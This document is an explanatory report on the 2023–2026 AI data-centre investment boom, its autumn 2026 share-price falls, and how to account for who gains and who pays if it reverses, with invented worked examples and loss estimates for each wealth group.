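# Who gains and who pays when an AI investment boom reverses

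## The AI investment boom and what a reversal is

Since 2023, technology companies have spent so much on data centres for artificial intelligence that this spending has become a main support of American economic growth. These data centres are large buildings full of computers with specialised chips, above all Nvidia's. The money goes on chips, computers, networking gear, land, energy and construction (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing. Share prices rose along with the spending, and the term "AI investment boom" covers both. In the autumn of 2026 those prices fell hard, raising the pressing question of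 who had gained from the boom and who would bear its costs if it ended.

A share is partial ownership of a company, with no promise of repayment, and is worth whatever the next buyer will pay. Debt is borrowed money that must be repaid on fixed dates, however the borrower is doing. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

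### Following one dollar

Suppose OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pays one dollar to rent computing power from the cloud provider CoreWeave. Some of that dollar came from subscribers and some from investors, because OpenAI still depends on outside money. In early December it was trying to raise $20 billion, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). CoreWeave pays part of the dollar as rent to the data centre's developer and part to the electric utility for power. The developer pays most of that rent to the lenders who financed the construction.

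A neocloud has to pay Nvidia when the chips arrive, long before they earn anything, and it usually borrows to do so. The part of OpenAI's payment that covers the chips then goes to the lender, whose money went to Nvidia months or years earlier. This order of payment matters more than the exact split. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia keeps what it has already received, and the neocloud, the developer and their lenders bear the shortfall first.

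Chip makers often finance their customers' purchases, as the European Central Bank (ECB) pointed out in a November review covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. This circular financing exposes the chip maker to losses if its customers fail. It also makes chip sales a poor guide to demand, since the seller supplied part of the buyers' money.

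### The size of the boom

The ECB cites forecasts that capital spending by America's biggest technology firms could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030, Croucher reports. If the count begins in 2026, that is an average of $1.1 trillion a year. This is consistent with technology analyst Dan Ives's estimate, quoted by Oreskovic, that big-company capex will comfortably pass $1 trillion in 2027. By comparison, razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI* puts the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at more than $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together. That figure comes second-hand from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Still, if the forecasts are right, big technology companies will soon spend about as much in one year as they recently did in two.

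New debt tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed also found more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven big companies. These are promises to pay later, such as leases that have not begun, which the companies do not record as debt. The ECB used a different method for eight companies and arrived at more than $4 trillion. The Fed's figure is the most the companies might have to pay, with no discount for payments that are years away, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt.

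### Why the hyperscalers now borrow

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers' older businesses, such as advertising and cloud services, generated enough cash that they needed little debt to build at this pace, at least until 2026, according to the Fed findings summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin published that January, argued that the spending ahead would force a shift from operating cash to debt. That shift had happened by November, when the ECB found that free cash flow had turned negative that year for most American hyperscalers.

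Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. A company that takes in $100 billion and spends $130 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $30 billion, and it must borrow the difference, sell shares or run down its savings. It can still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. If the $130 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, only $26 billion counts against this year's profit. This is why the ECB could report negative cash flow at the hyperscalers and also concede, as Croucher notes, that their earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

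Lenders have so far been willing to fund the hyperscalers. ECB president Christine Lagarde told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy bond issuance had raised the companies' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros, but that euro-area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly (Lagarde 2026). She was writing two weeks before the worst of the market's fall. The shift to borrowing matters because a company that borrows has to persuade lenders each time, whereas one spending its own cash can keep building for as long as its managers like.

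### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a lasting fall in AI share prices, in AI investment, or in borrowers' ability to repay AI debt. Any one of these can happen without the other two, though people tend to call them all a "crash".

A fall in share prices does not by itself move any cash. If Nvidia, worth nearly $4 trillion in late November, permanently lost 40% of its value, its owners would be about $1.6 trillion poorer on paper, but its orders and its customers' loans would not change overnight. In 2025, share prices fell for a while and data-centre construction continued. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell into a correction that March over the Trump administration's trade war, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

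Companies can also cut investment while share prices hold up. If yearly spending halved from $1 trillion, chip makers, builders and equipment suppliers would lose $500 billion of orders a year, and their shares would surely fall. The hyperscalers would keep the cash, though, and their shares might rise. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, made the point about cash to Reuters in November. Investment can also fall for reasons that aren't financial. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction, which some voters and politicians want, could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

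A single borrower can default by missing one payment, even in a year of record share prices and record building elsewhere. For example, a developer with five tenants paying equal rent might spend 90 cents of every dollar of rent on its loans (an invented figure). If one tenant leaves early, the developer collects only 80 cents for every dollar it collected before and cannot pay its lenders. A late opening can also cause a default, because interest starts on the day of the loan, before the building is working and bringing in rent.

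The three do reinforce one another. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money by selling shares, so they build less, and chip makers' profits fall. A default makes lenders warier of similar borrowers. But these effects take months to appear, and sometimes they don't appear at all.

### Autumn 2026

The S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite both peaked on 6 October. The falls in late October were clearest in individual companies. Intel's shares were down more than 25% just after the market opened on 30 October, and Nvidia's fell in each of the seven weeks to 20 November. Over those weeks Nvidia's share price fell 46% and its market value fell by about $2.6 trillion, according to *美股收盘* (2026) from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 (Cailian Press).

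The first broad plunge came on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which the Democrats took back Congress and voters backed limits on data centres. Oreskovic reported that the Nasdaq Composite was down 5.2% at midday. Reuters reported that a semiconductor share index had fallen by as much as 11.2%, and that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record. Both index figures are from during trading and may differ from the close.

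On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned amid a personal scandal. Nvidia then reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before, but investors kept selling. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and they fell about 9% the next day. Over the week to 20 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 10.02% and the S&P 500 lost 8.61%, according to 财联社. It reported closing levels of 22,617.73 for the Nasdaq and 6,910.39 for the S&P 500, as did the Associated Press story that NPR carried and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Croucher calls it the Nasdaq's steepest weekly drop since 2020, but the Associated Press put it just short of that mark, and Xinhua called it the worst week since April 2025.

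Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. The company's shares jumped 31%, the Nasdaq rose 6.51% to 24,089.56 and the S&P 500 rose 4.73% to 7,237.17, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 recovered about half of the previous week's loss, as the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported, and the Nasdaq recovered about 58%, based on the weekly percentages above.

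Technology shares dropped again on 4 December. Nvidia fell almost 8% on a report that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the regulator, and CoreWeave fell 12%. The other news, according to Deutscher, was that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, when the company had expected nearly 20% more. Anthropic's shares rose 4% the same day.

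The first kind of reversal has begun, if the lower prices last. Two months is too short to tell, but even after the rebound of 23 November the S&P 500 was more than 5% below its October peak. Investment has not reversed, though Ives's forecasts imply slower growth from a very high level. He now expects the growth of capex to peak in 2027, rather than 2028 or 2029, and thinks developers will drop at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. News reports from these weeks describe more expensive insurance and warier lenders, but no missed payments by a large AI borrower.

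### Correction or bust

Investors call a fall of 10% from the peak a correction and a fall of 20% a bear market. The more important question is whether prices are settling at a more sensible level while the building and the repayments continue, or whether the fall in prices is the first stage of all three reversals together.

Those who see the fall as a correction can point out that business has held up. Nvidia's sales doubled, and the hyperscalers are earning roughly what investors expected. Part of the November fall was a reaction to one man losing his job, and it reversed when he got the job back. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade noted that only five of the last fifteen corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia's sales are its customers' capital spending, so they confirm that the building continues but are little evidence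 of whether it is profitable. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November, which accounts for less than a quarter of the more than $4 trillion in market value that Nasdaq companies lost that week. The narrower Nasdaq 100 had already fallen 20% from its peak on the day Larkin's figure appeared.

A better argument for resilience is that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much more of the money in this cycle, as Slok (2026) contends in a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking. A bank's depositors can ask for their money back overnight, whereas a pension fund with obligations twenty years out can hold a twenty-year data-centre loan through a downturn. This makes a sudden run on the lenders less likely, but it does not make the tenant any more likely to pay, and the chips will be obsolete long before the loan ends. ECB researchers list loans that outlast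 the assets they financed among the resemblances to 2008.

The case for a bust starts from the same dependence on lenders. Current share prices rest on what the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls "very ambitious earnings expectations", and the companies are taking on more debt as borrowing gets more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5% in late November, and investors thought another rate rise at the Fed's December meeting was nearly certain. I think the OpenAI news is the most telling of these weeks because it concerns what customers will pay rather than the mood of investors.

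The shortfall is at one company, though, and a source told CNBC that OpenAI still regards the broader trend as strong. Anthropic's shares rose the same day, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to a rival.

Both sides cite the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s as a precedent, when companies laid far more cable than anyone yet needed. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, investment in data centres may soon grow faster than investment did in that boom. Demand for the networks eventually caught up, but many of the companies that built them had gone bankrupt by then. AI could likewise do everything its backers hope and still ruin many of the people who paid for it, if the revenue arrives after the loans fall due.

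The evidence up to early December 2026 fits a correction better than a bust, since neither spending nor debt repayment has collapsed. But spending would hold up for a while in a bust too, because companies follow plans and contracts they settled months before. The hyperscalers' 2027 budgets, and the extra interest that lenders demand from them, will show sooner than the Nasdaq whether this is a bust.

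## Setting up the account: groups, baseline and dates

The steps for working out who gained and who paid are the same whether the autumn's fall in share prices turns out to be a correction or a bust. The first is to list the roles through which the boom affects people and trace each one to households. The second is to choose a baseline, the situation against which gains and losses are measured, and fix the start and end dates. The third is to separate transfers, where one group's loss is another group's equal gain, from lost resources, the labour and materials that went into something worth less than it cost. A small invented example shows why these steps matter.

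### One data centre, 100 shares

Early investors pay $1,000 for 100 shares in a new company, which spends all the money on a data centre. AI shares boom, and the early investors sell 60 of their shares to savers at $50 each, for $3,000. Then the price falls to $5 and stays there. Assume that $5 is the right price, so the data centre is worth $500, and that the company has paid no dividends.

The early investors have paid $1,000, collected $3,000 and still hold 40 shares worth $200, so they are $2,200 ahead. The savers have paid $3,000 for 60 shares now worth $300, so they are $2,700 behind. Together the two groups are $500 worse off, which is the gap between what the data centre cost and what it is worth. Headlines, though, would report a loss of $4,500, because the company's market value has fallen from $5,000 at the peak to $500.

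Most of what the savers lost became the early investors' gain. The savers overpaid by $45 a share, or $2,700 on 60 shares, all of which was a transfer to the early investors. The early investors also bore the $500 lost on the data centre, so their net gain was $2,200. This split assumes the shares were worth $5 all along. If they were worth $10 on the day of the sale and bad luck reduced their value to $5, the transfer was $2,400 and the savers bore $300 of the lost resources. Each group's final result is the same either way.

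*Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis, tells agencies to leave transfers out of the total and to discuss separately who gains and loses by them. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) also allows analysts to enter a transfer twice, as a cost to the payer and a benefit to the recipient. Entering it twice suits the AI boom better because the question is who ends up with the money.

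### From roles to households

The boom affects people as shareholders, lenders, electricity customers, taxpayers, workers and users of AI. This list leaves out companies because, as OMB puts it, businesses are "merely intermediaries" and households are the ultimate recipients of income. If CoreWeave loses a customer, its shareholders, its lenders and perhaps its staff bear the loss. UK government guidance lets analysts treat businesses as a separate group, which is easier to measure but leaves open who ends up poorer.

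Most households hold several roles at once. Another invented example is a nurse in Virginia with $50,000 in a retirement fund that keeps 30% of its money in AI-related shares. If those shares fall 40%, she loses $6,000 on paper. The fund may also own data-centre loans, which would make her a lender without her knowing it. If data centres add $10 a month to her electricity bill, she pays $120 more a year. She also pays $20 a month for a chatbot that she would keep even at $35, so she gets $180 a year of value above what she pays. Economists call this consumer surplus, and leaving it out would make it look as if AI users gained nothing.

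Her $6,000 is hard to interpret because she will keep buying shares for another thirty years. *Asset-Price Redistribution*, by Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, shows that higher asset prices help people who sell, hurt people who buy, and give anyone who does neither a paper gain that doesn't make them better off. By the same reasoning, a fall in prices helps a young saver. But the paper's formula holds the assets' future income constant. If AI shares fall because investors no longer expect the profits to arrive, the shares she already owns will pay her less, and the ones she buys next year will be cheaper only because they will pay less too.

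A worker's gain from a job is its pay minus what they could earn elsewhere. An electrician who earns $120,000 a year building data centres, and could earn $90,000 elsewhere, gains $30,000 a year. This follows from the circular's advice to assume that people and materials would otherwise have found work. The assumption is reasonable in a boom but weak in a slump, when the $90,000 job may have gone too.

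### Three baselines

Change the baseline and the same share trades give different results. In a boom that lasts, the price stays at $50.

| | Lasting boom, compared with no boom | Reversal, compared with lasting boom | Reversal, compared with no boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors | +$4,000 | −$1,800 | +$2,200 |
| Savers | $0 | −$2,700 | −$2,700 |
| Everyone | +$4,000 | −$4,500 | −$500 |

The early investors have $2,200 more than they would have had without a boom, and $1,800 less than they would have had if it had lasted. A founder who complains of heavy losses and a saver who says that the founder made a fortune can both be right, because they are using different baselines.

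The headline figure of $4,500 is also the loss compared with a boom that lasts. That comparison is fair only if the data centre could have earned its owners $5,000. Otherwise, the $50 price was a mistake and the $4,500 of value never existed.

For choices that governments make after the fall, the right baseline is a boom that has already reversed. Suppose the government buys the savers' shares at $15 each. It pays $900 for shares worth $300, which transfers $600 from taxpayers to savers. The savers are $600 better off than in a reversal with no rescue, but still $2,100 worse off than if there had been no boom. The *Green Book* tells officials to ignore sunk costs, money already spent that no decision can recover, so the $1,000 spent on building the data centre should not affect the decision on the rescue. It does belong in an account of the whole boom, which looks backwards.

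A world without the boom is also hard to describe, because the money would have been spent on something else. West (2026) argued in June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that AI spending is pulling capital away from other productive parts of the economy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone reported $130.65 billion of capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026. If the $1,000 in the example would otherwise have built a warehouse worth $1,100, the lost resources are $600 instead of $500. West points to small businesses scaling back their investment plans, but tariffs and high interest rates could explain much of that, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

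Official forecasts are a poor substitute for a no-boom baseline. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, already assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. This would make productivity about 1% higher after ten years, and measuring AI's benefits against the forecast would leave out that gain.

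The baseline for wages is also hard to set. The labour share, roughly the part of national output that goes to wages, fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Because the decline began long before 2023, the labour share would probably be low even without the boom, and only the fall beyond that level could count as a cost of AI.

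A lasting boom could take several forms. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said at Yale in November that AI might become a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely, or might enrich the owners of a few winning companies. Dynan and colleagues quantify similar possibilities. In one scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the economy is about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be, and everyone's income rises in proportion. In another, growth is the same but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people. If the boom reversed, a household outside that fifth would lose a good deal in the first scenario but no income in the second. Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and nobody else has a firm basis for doing so.

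### Dates

The account starts at the beginning of 2023, when the boom began. Starting it on 6 October 2026, the day the S&P 500 peaked, would leave out all the gains people made before then.

The end date is harder to choose. Nvidia's rebound on 23 November cut the loss on its shares since early October from 46% to about 29%, so an account that ended one trading day earlier would have overstated the loss by more than half. For shares, it is better to wait until the price has been steady for some months.

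The account needs to cover a much longer period for electricity customers, since they pay for power lines over decades. The *Green Book* uses 60 years for infrastructure and new buildings, and 10 years for most other things. An account that ended at the close of 2027 would include nearly all of the early shareholders' gains and almost none of the bills for new lines.

To add up sums from different years, analysts discount the later ones, because future money is worth less than money now. The 1992 circular's standard rate was 7% a year after inflation. At that rate, a line that costs customers $100 a year for 20 years counts as about $1,060 today, although they pay a total of $2,000. At 3% it counts as about $1,490. A higher rate gives less weight to people who pay late, so any total should be reported with its rate.

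### Why a bust does not undo the boom

When a price returns to where it started, the money does not go back to the people who paid it. In the example, the early investors keep their $3,000 whatever the shares do next. CEPR (2013), a Washington think tank, cites Steve Case, a founder of the internet company AOL, who sold his stake at the peak of the dot-com bubble, while the big losers were the shareholders of Time Warner, the media group that merged with AOL. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) found that in China's 2014–15 crash, the biggest 0.5% of household investors gained 250 billion yuan through trading and the bottom 85% lost as much.

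A debt also stays the same size when the assets bought with it lose value. Suppose the savers had borrowed half of their $3,000, with the shares as the lender's only security. Once the shares are worth $300, the savers can hand them over and owe nothing more, having lost $1,500 of their own money. The lender has $300 of shares in place of a $1,500 loan, a loss of $1,200. The combined loss is still $2,700, but the lender, who never bought a share, bears almost half of it.

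The same is true of equipment. If a data centre closes after a utility has built a power line for it, the utility still has to recover the cost, often from its other customers. Some equipment remains useful, though, so a line that later serves a factory is not a complete loss.

Guarantees also move losses. Under a residual value guarantee, a company promises to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount. Suppose a technology company guaranteed the $1,000 data centre at $800 and the owners can sell it for only $500. The technology company pays them $300, and they bear the remaining $200. The guarantee doesn't change the $500 of lost resources, but it moves $300 of the loss to the guarantor's shareholders, who may include the nurse's retirement fund.

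### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat the fall in a company's market value as the cost to society. In the example, that puts the cost at $4,500, when the resources lost are worth $500. Asking what labour, equipment or useful service was wasted helps catch the mistake. Falling prices can do real damage afterwards, if households spend less and companies lay people off, but that damage must be estimated separately.

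Measuring from the peak is a related error, because it treats a lasting boom as the baseline. Phrases such as "wiped out" and "since its high" are usually signs of this error. An investor who had bought Nvidia at a fifth of its early-October price still had 2.7 times the original stake on 20 November, after the stock's long slide.

Double counting is harder to spot because each figure can be correct. Suppose a bankrupt tenant misses $100 of rent. The developer misses a $100 loan payment as a result, and the pension fund that made the loan has $100 less for its members. Three organisations have each reported a $100 loss, but households are only $100 poorer. Tracing each loss to the household that bears it removes the repeats. The same error occurs when the fall in a company's share price is added to the profits the company will no longer make, because the price was already an estimate of those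 profits.

An average can hide large gains and losses. If the example has 10 early investors and 90 savers, the average person loses $5, while each saver loses $30 and each early investor gains $220. Fagereng and colleagues found the same pattern in Norway, where asset prices, including house prices, rose between 1994 and 2019. The average person gained about $10,000, but someone at the 1st percentile lost $185,000 and someone at the 99th gained $273,000. The average gain was also misleading because it came at the expense of the Norwegian government, whose sovereign wealth fund was buying assets at the higher prices. Households will eventually pay for that through higher taxes or lower benefits, so leaving out this cost overstates their gains.

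### The blank table

An account of the whole boom can use a table much like the one for the 100 shares. Its "boom" column compares a lasting boom with no boom, and its "reversal" column compares the reversal with a lasting boom. The two columns add up to the net result, which compares the reversal with no boom. Economists call this layout a Kaldor-Hicks tableau. *Using the Kaldor-Hicks tableau format for cost-benefit analysis and policy evaluation* (Krutilla, 2005) recommends it for showing who gains and loses alongside the total. The name refers to a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In the share example they could not, because the early investors' $2,200 gain would not cover the savers' $2,700 loss.

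| Group | What to count | Boom | Reversal | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who sold before the fall | Sale price minus purchase price | | | |
| Shareholders who still hold | Present value minus purchase price | | | |
| Lenders | Extra interest minus unpaid loans | | | |
| Electricity customers | Change in bills due to data centres | | | |
| Taxpayers and local communities | Tax revenue minus tax breaks, public services, rescues and local nuisance | | | |
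| Workers | Pay minus pay in the next-best job | | | |
| AI users | Value of the service minus its price | | | |
| **Everyone** | Sum of the rows above | | | |
| Owners of computing capacity | Profits and losses, already in the shareholders' and lenders' rows | | | |
| Other countries | The part of each row that falls abroad | | | |

The last two rows are below the total because adding them would count the same money twice. They are still worth filling in because, if all the savers in the example lived abroad, the early investors' country would show a gain of $2,200 from a venture that left the world $500 poorer. OMB has American agencies count effects on US citizens and report foreign effects separately, so the savers' $2,700 loss would be a separate entry.

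### The common scenario

Every worked figure for the reversal uses the same assumptions, so that the rows are comparable. AI-related shares fall 40% from their late-November 2026 prices and stay down. Yearly AI investment halves from about $1 trillion. One data-centre tenant in five leaves before its lease ends. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast.

The common scenario is milder than some professional scenarios. S&P Global (December 2025) modelled a sharp sell-off in AI shares followed by defaults at heavily indebted technology companies. In that scenario, the S&P 500 lost more than half its value, and the United States lost more than 2.5 million jobs but avoided a recession. In the common scenario, shares in AI-related companies fall 40%. Even if those companies made up half of the S&P 500, the index would fall only 20%, provided other shares held steady.

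Since nobody knows the right numbers, it helps to find the value at which each result would change, which the *Green Book* calls a switching value. In the share example, society breaks even if the final price is $10, and the savers break even only at $50. The early investors have no switching value, because they are $2,000 ahead even if the shares become worthless. The developer in the earlier example, which owed its lenders 90 cents of every dollar of rent, breaks even if it loses a tenth of its rent. If it owed 75 cents, it could lose a fifth and still pay.

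## Working out what shareholders gain and lose

The shareholders' rows are a good place to start because the Federal Reserve estimates every quarter how much each wealth group owns in shares. Each group's loss, like the nurse's $6,000 loss, is the value of its shares multiplied by the fraction in AI-related companies and by the 40% fall, assuming other shares hold their value.

### Where the numbers come from

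Every three years, the Survey of Consumer Finances records what a sample of American families own and owe. The latest results, in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), cover 2025. The Distributional Financial Accounts are less detailed but more up to date. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, Federal Reserve staff divide the national total for each asset among wealth groups in the survey's proportions, and forecast those proportions for quarters after the latest survey.

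In the second quarter of 2026 the richest 0.1% of households held $16.2 trillion in shares and mutual funds, and the rest of the top 1% held $16.7 trillion (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). The next 9% held $24.0 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*). These figures leave out pensions. These three groups, the top 10%, owned 88% of the total, while the next 40% owned 11% and the bottom half 0.6% (Liverance 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*). The total was therefore about $64.7 trillion.

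Calculating losses as a share of wealth also requires each group's net worth, which is what it owns minus what it owes. The top 1% had 32.5% of household net worth, the next 9% had 36.4%, the next 40% had 28.8% and the bottom half had 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). Since the top 0.1% had 15%, or nearly $28 trillion, all households together had about $186 trillion. The Fed counts 136,779 households in the top 0.1%, which implies about 137 million households nationwide.

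The least reliable number here is the fraction of shares that are AI-related, which has no official definition. Economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of shares. The calculations here use 30% for everyone, as for the nurse's retirement fund. That is probably too low for a fund of large American companies, since Nvidia alone made up 7.58% of one big S&P 500 fund in March, according to Ehsan (2026), in *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time*. But the Fed's category also includes small companies and bond funds. If the fraction were half, every loss below would be five-thirds as large.

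### The loss for each wealth group

If 30% of shares fall by 40%, every group loses 12% of the value of its shares. The next 9% lose $2.9 trillion, or about $234,000 for each of the group's 12.3 million households. The total loss is 4.3% of the group's net worth of about $68 trillion.

| Wealth group | Shares and funds, outside pensions | Total loss | Loss per household | Loss as share of wealth |
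|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $16.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $14.2 million | 7.0% |
| Rest of top 1% | $16.7 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.6 million | 6.2% |
| Next 9% | $24.0 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $234,000 | 4.3% |
| Next 40% | $7.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $16,000 | 1.6% |
| Bottom half | $0.4 trillion | $0.05 trillion | $700 | 1.1% |
| **All households** | $64.7 trillion | $7.8 trillion | $57,000 | 4.2% |

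These holdings are from 30 June, but the scenario starts from late-November prices. The market peaked in October and then fell, so the June figures could be somewhat too high or too low.

The $7.8 trillion is less than the $10.7 trillion rise in household stock holdings in the second quarter alone, according to Liverance. The next 9% had $12.6 trillion in shares and funds at the end of 2022, just before the boom. By the table's measures, they gain $11.4 trillion in the boom and lose $2.9 trillion in the reversal, for a net gain of about $8.5 trillion. The boom figure is an upper limit, because the group also bought more shares over those years and prices would probably have risen somewhat without AI.

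Past falls were much larger. The same group's holdings shrank by 43% between early 2000 and early 2003 and did not recover until 2006. They shrank by 47% between the third quarter of 2007 and early 2009 and did not recover until 2012. Households also have more at stake now, since shares made up a record 33% of their wealth at the end of 2025, against about 27% at the height of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

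### Why dollars and percentages rank people differently

An average household in the top 0.1% loses about 20,000 times as many dollars as one in the bottom half, but only about six times as large a percentage of its wealth. That percentage depends on what else a household owns and how much it owes. More than half of the top 0.1%'s assets are shares and funds, while most of the bottom half's wealth is in mortgaged homes.

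In the table, richer groups lose more by both measures, but an individual household can easily lose a larger share of its net worth than a richer one. A renter with $30,000 in a retirement account, all in shares, and $10,000 of student debt loses $3,600, which is 18% of a net worth of $20,000. The average household in the top 0.1% loses $14.2 million, but that is only 7% of its net worth.

The order of the bottom two groups is uncertain too. If the bottom half owned about 0.9% of shares instead of 0.6%, it would lose a larger part of its wealth than the next 40%, although its loss per household would be about $1,000, compared with $16,000 for the next 40%. Its true share may be that high, because the June release of the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* put it at 1.1% for the first quarter. Ownership rarely halves in three months, so the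 0.6% figure probably reflects a revision.

Averages also obscure how many families own no shares. Only 56% of families held shares in any form in 2025, including through funds and retirement accounts, and 19% owned them directly, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026). The median direct holding was $30,000, but a few very large portfolios raised the mean to $524,300. A family with $30,000 entirely in AI shares would lose $12,000, more than three times the loss on a mixed portfolio of the same size.

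### Retirement accounts and pension funds

Nearly 55% of families have a retirement account, and the median value is $106,000 (Revell 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). In a 401(k), the usual workplace account, the worker owns the investments and bears the whole loss. Liverance calculates from the 2025 survey that the top 10% own about 82% of stock when retirement accounts are counted, compared with 88% when they are not.

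Ehsan reports that households held $74.0 trillion of shares in mid-2026, including those held for them by pension plans, life insurers and similar institutions. If the top 10% of households hold 82% of that total, they lose an average of about $530,000 each, or 5.7% of their wealth, and the other 90% lose about $13,000 each, or 2.8%. Retirement accounts nearly double the loss for the other 90%, which would be about $7,300 without them. The $13,000 is a little too high, because part of the $74.0 trillion backs traditional pensions.

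In a traditional pension, the employer promises a fixed income, so if the fund's shares fall, the employer has to pay more into the fund. That cost falls mainly on shareholders at a private company and on taxpayers at a school district, or on teachers if the district raises their contributions. The loss therefore belongs in those groups' rows of the table, and entering it for pensioners as well would count it twice. Members lose directly only if the employer fails or cuts benefits. Pension funds also lend to data-centre owners, which is a separate risk.

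Retirement wealth is spread more evenly than other share wealth. The rest of the top 1% (the 99th to 99.9th percentiles) owns about 26% of shares and funds outside pensions. In early 2026, it held only 10.6% of the wealth in 401(k)-type plans and 5.0% of traditional pension wealth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* and its companion series on *Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*.

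### Founders, employees and foreign owners

The Fed's totals include founders' shares, but the assumption that everyone holds the same mix of shares hides how heavily founders depend on one company. If the top 0.1% had half of its shares in AI companies, its average loss would rise from $14.2 million to $23.7 million, or from 7.0% to 11.6% of its wealth.

Founders would mostly lose paper gains, and most would still be far richer than if the boom had never happened. Employees are in a weaker position. Many accepted shares in place of higher pay, so their gain is the value of the shares minus the salary they gave up. They can also lose their jobs and savings at the same time. American employees often also owe income tax on the value of their shares on the day they receive them, so an employee who received $100,000 of shares and kept them through a 40% fall would have paid tax on $100,000 but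 hold shares worth $60,000.

Foreign investors would also bear part of the loss. On 30 June the whole US stock market was worth $123.7 trillion, and American households held $74.0 trillion of it, or about 60%, directly and indirectly. Foreign investors own much of the rest, along with American institutions such as endowments. If the whole market fell 12%, shareholders would lose $14.8 trillion, of which American households would bear about $8.9 trillion. Foreign investors would bear at most the other $5.9 trillion.

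### People close to retirement

A fall in share prices does less damage to a young worker's retirement because young workers can still save from future pay, which the fall does not reduce. Suppose the nurse, who has $50,000 in her retirement fund, will save $8,000 a year for the next thirty years. Discounted at 3%, those future savings are worth about $157,000 today, so her $6,000 loss is about 3% of her current and future savings combined. A 65-year-old with $500,000 in shares and no future pay loses $60,000, or 12%, and has 12% less to spend from savings each year for life.

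Many older savers have less than that in shares. At one large 401(k) provider, 63% of workers had all their savings in a target-date fund at the end of 2025, according to Ehsan. These funds move money from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. If the 65-year-old's fund had half its money in shares, the loss would be $30,000, or 6%.

Liverance advises people near retirement to keep a few years' spending money outside shares. This protects against a temporary fall, because a retiree can live on the cash until prices recover. It does little in the common scenario, where prices stay down.

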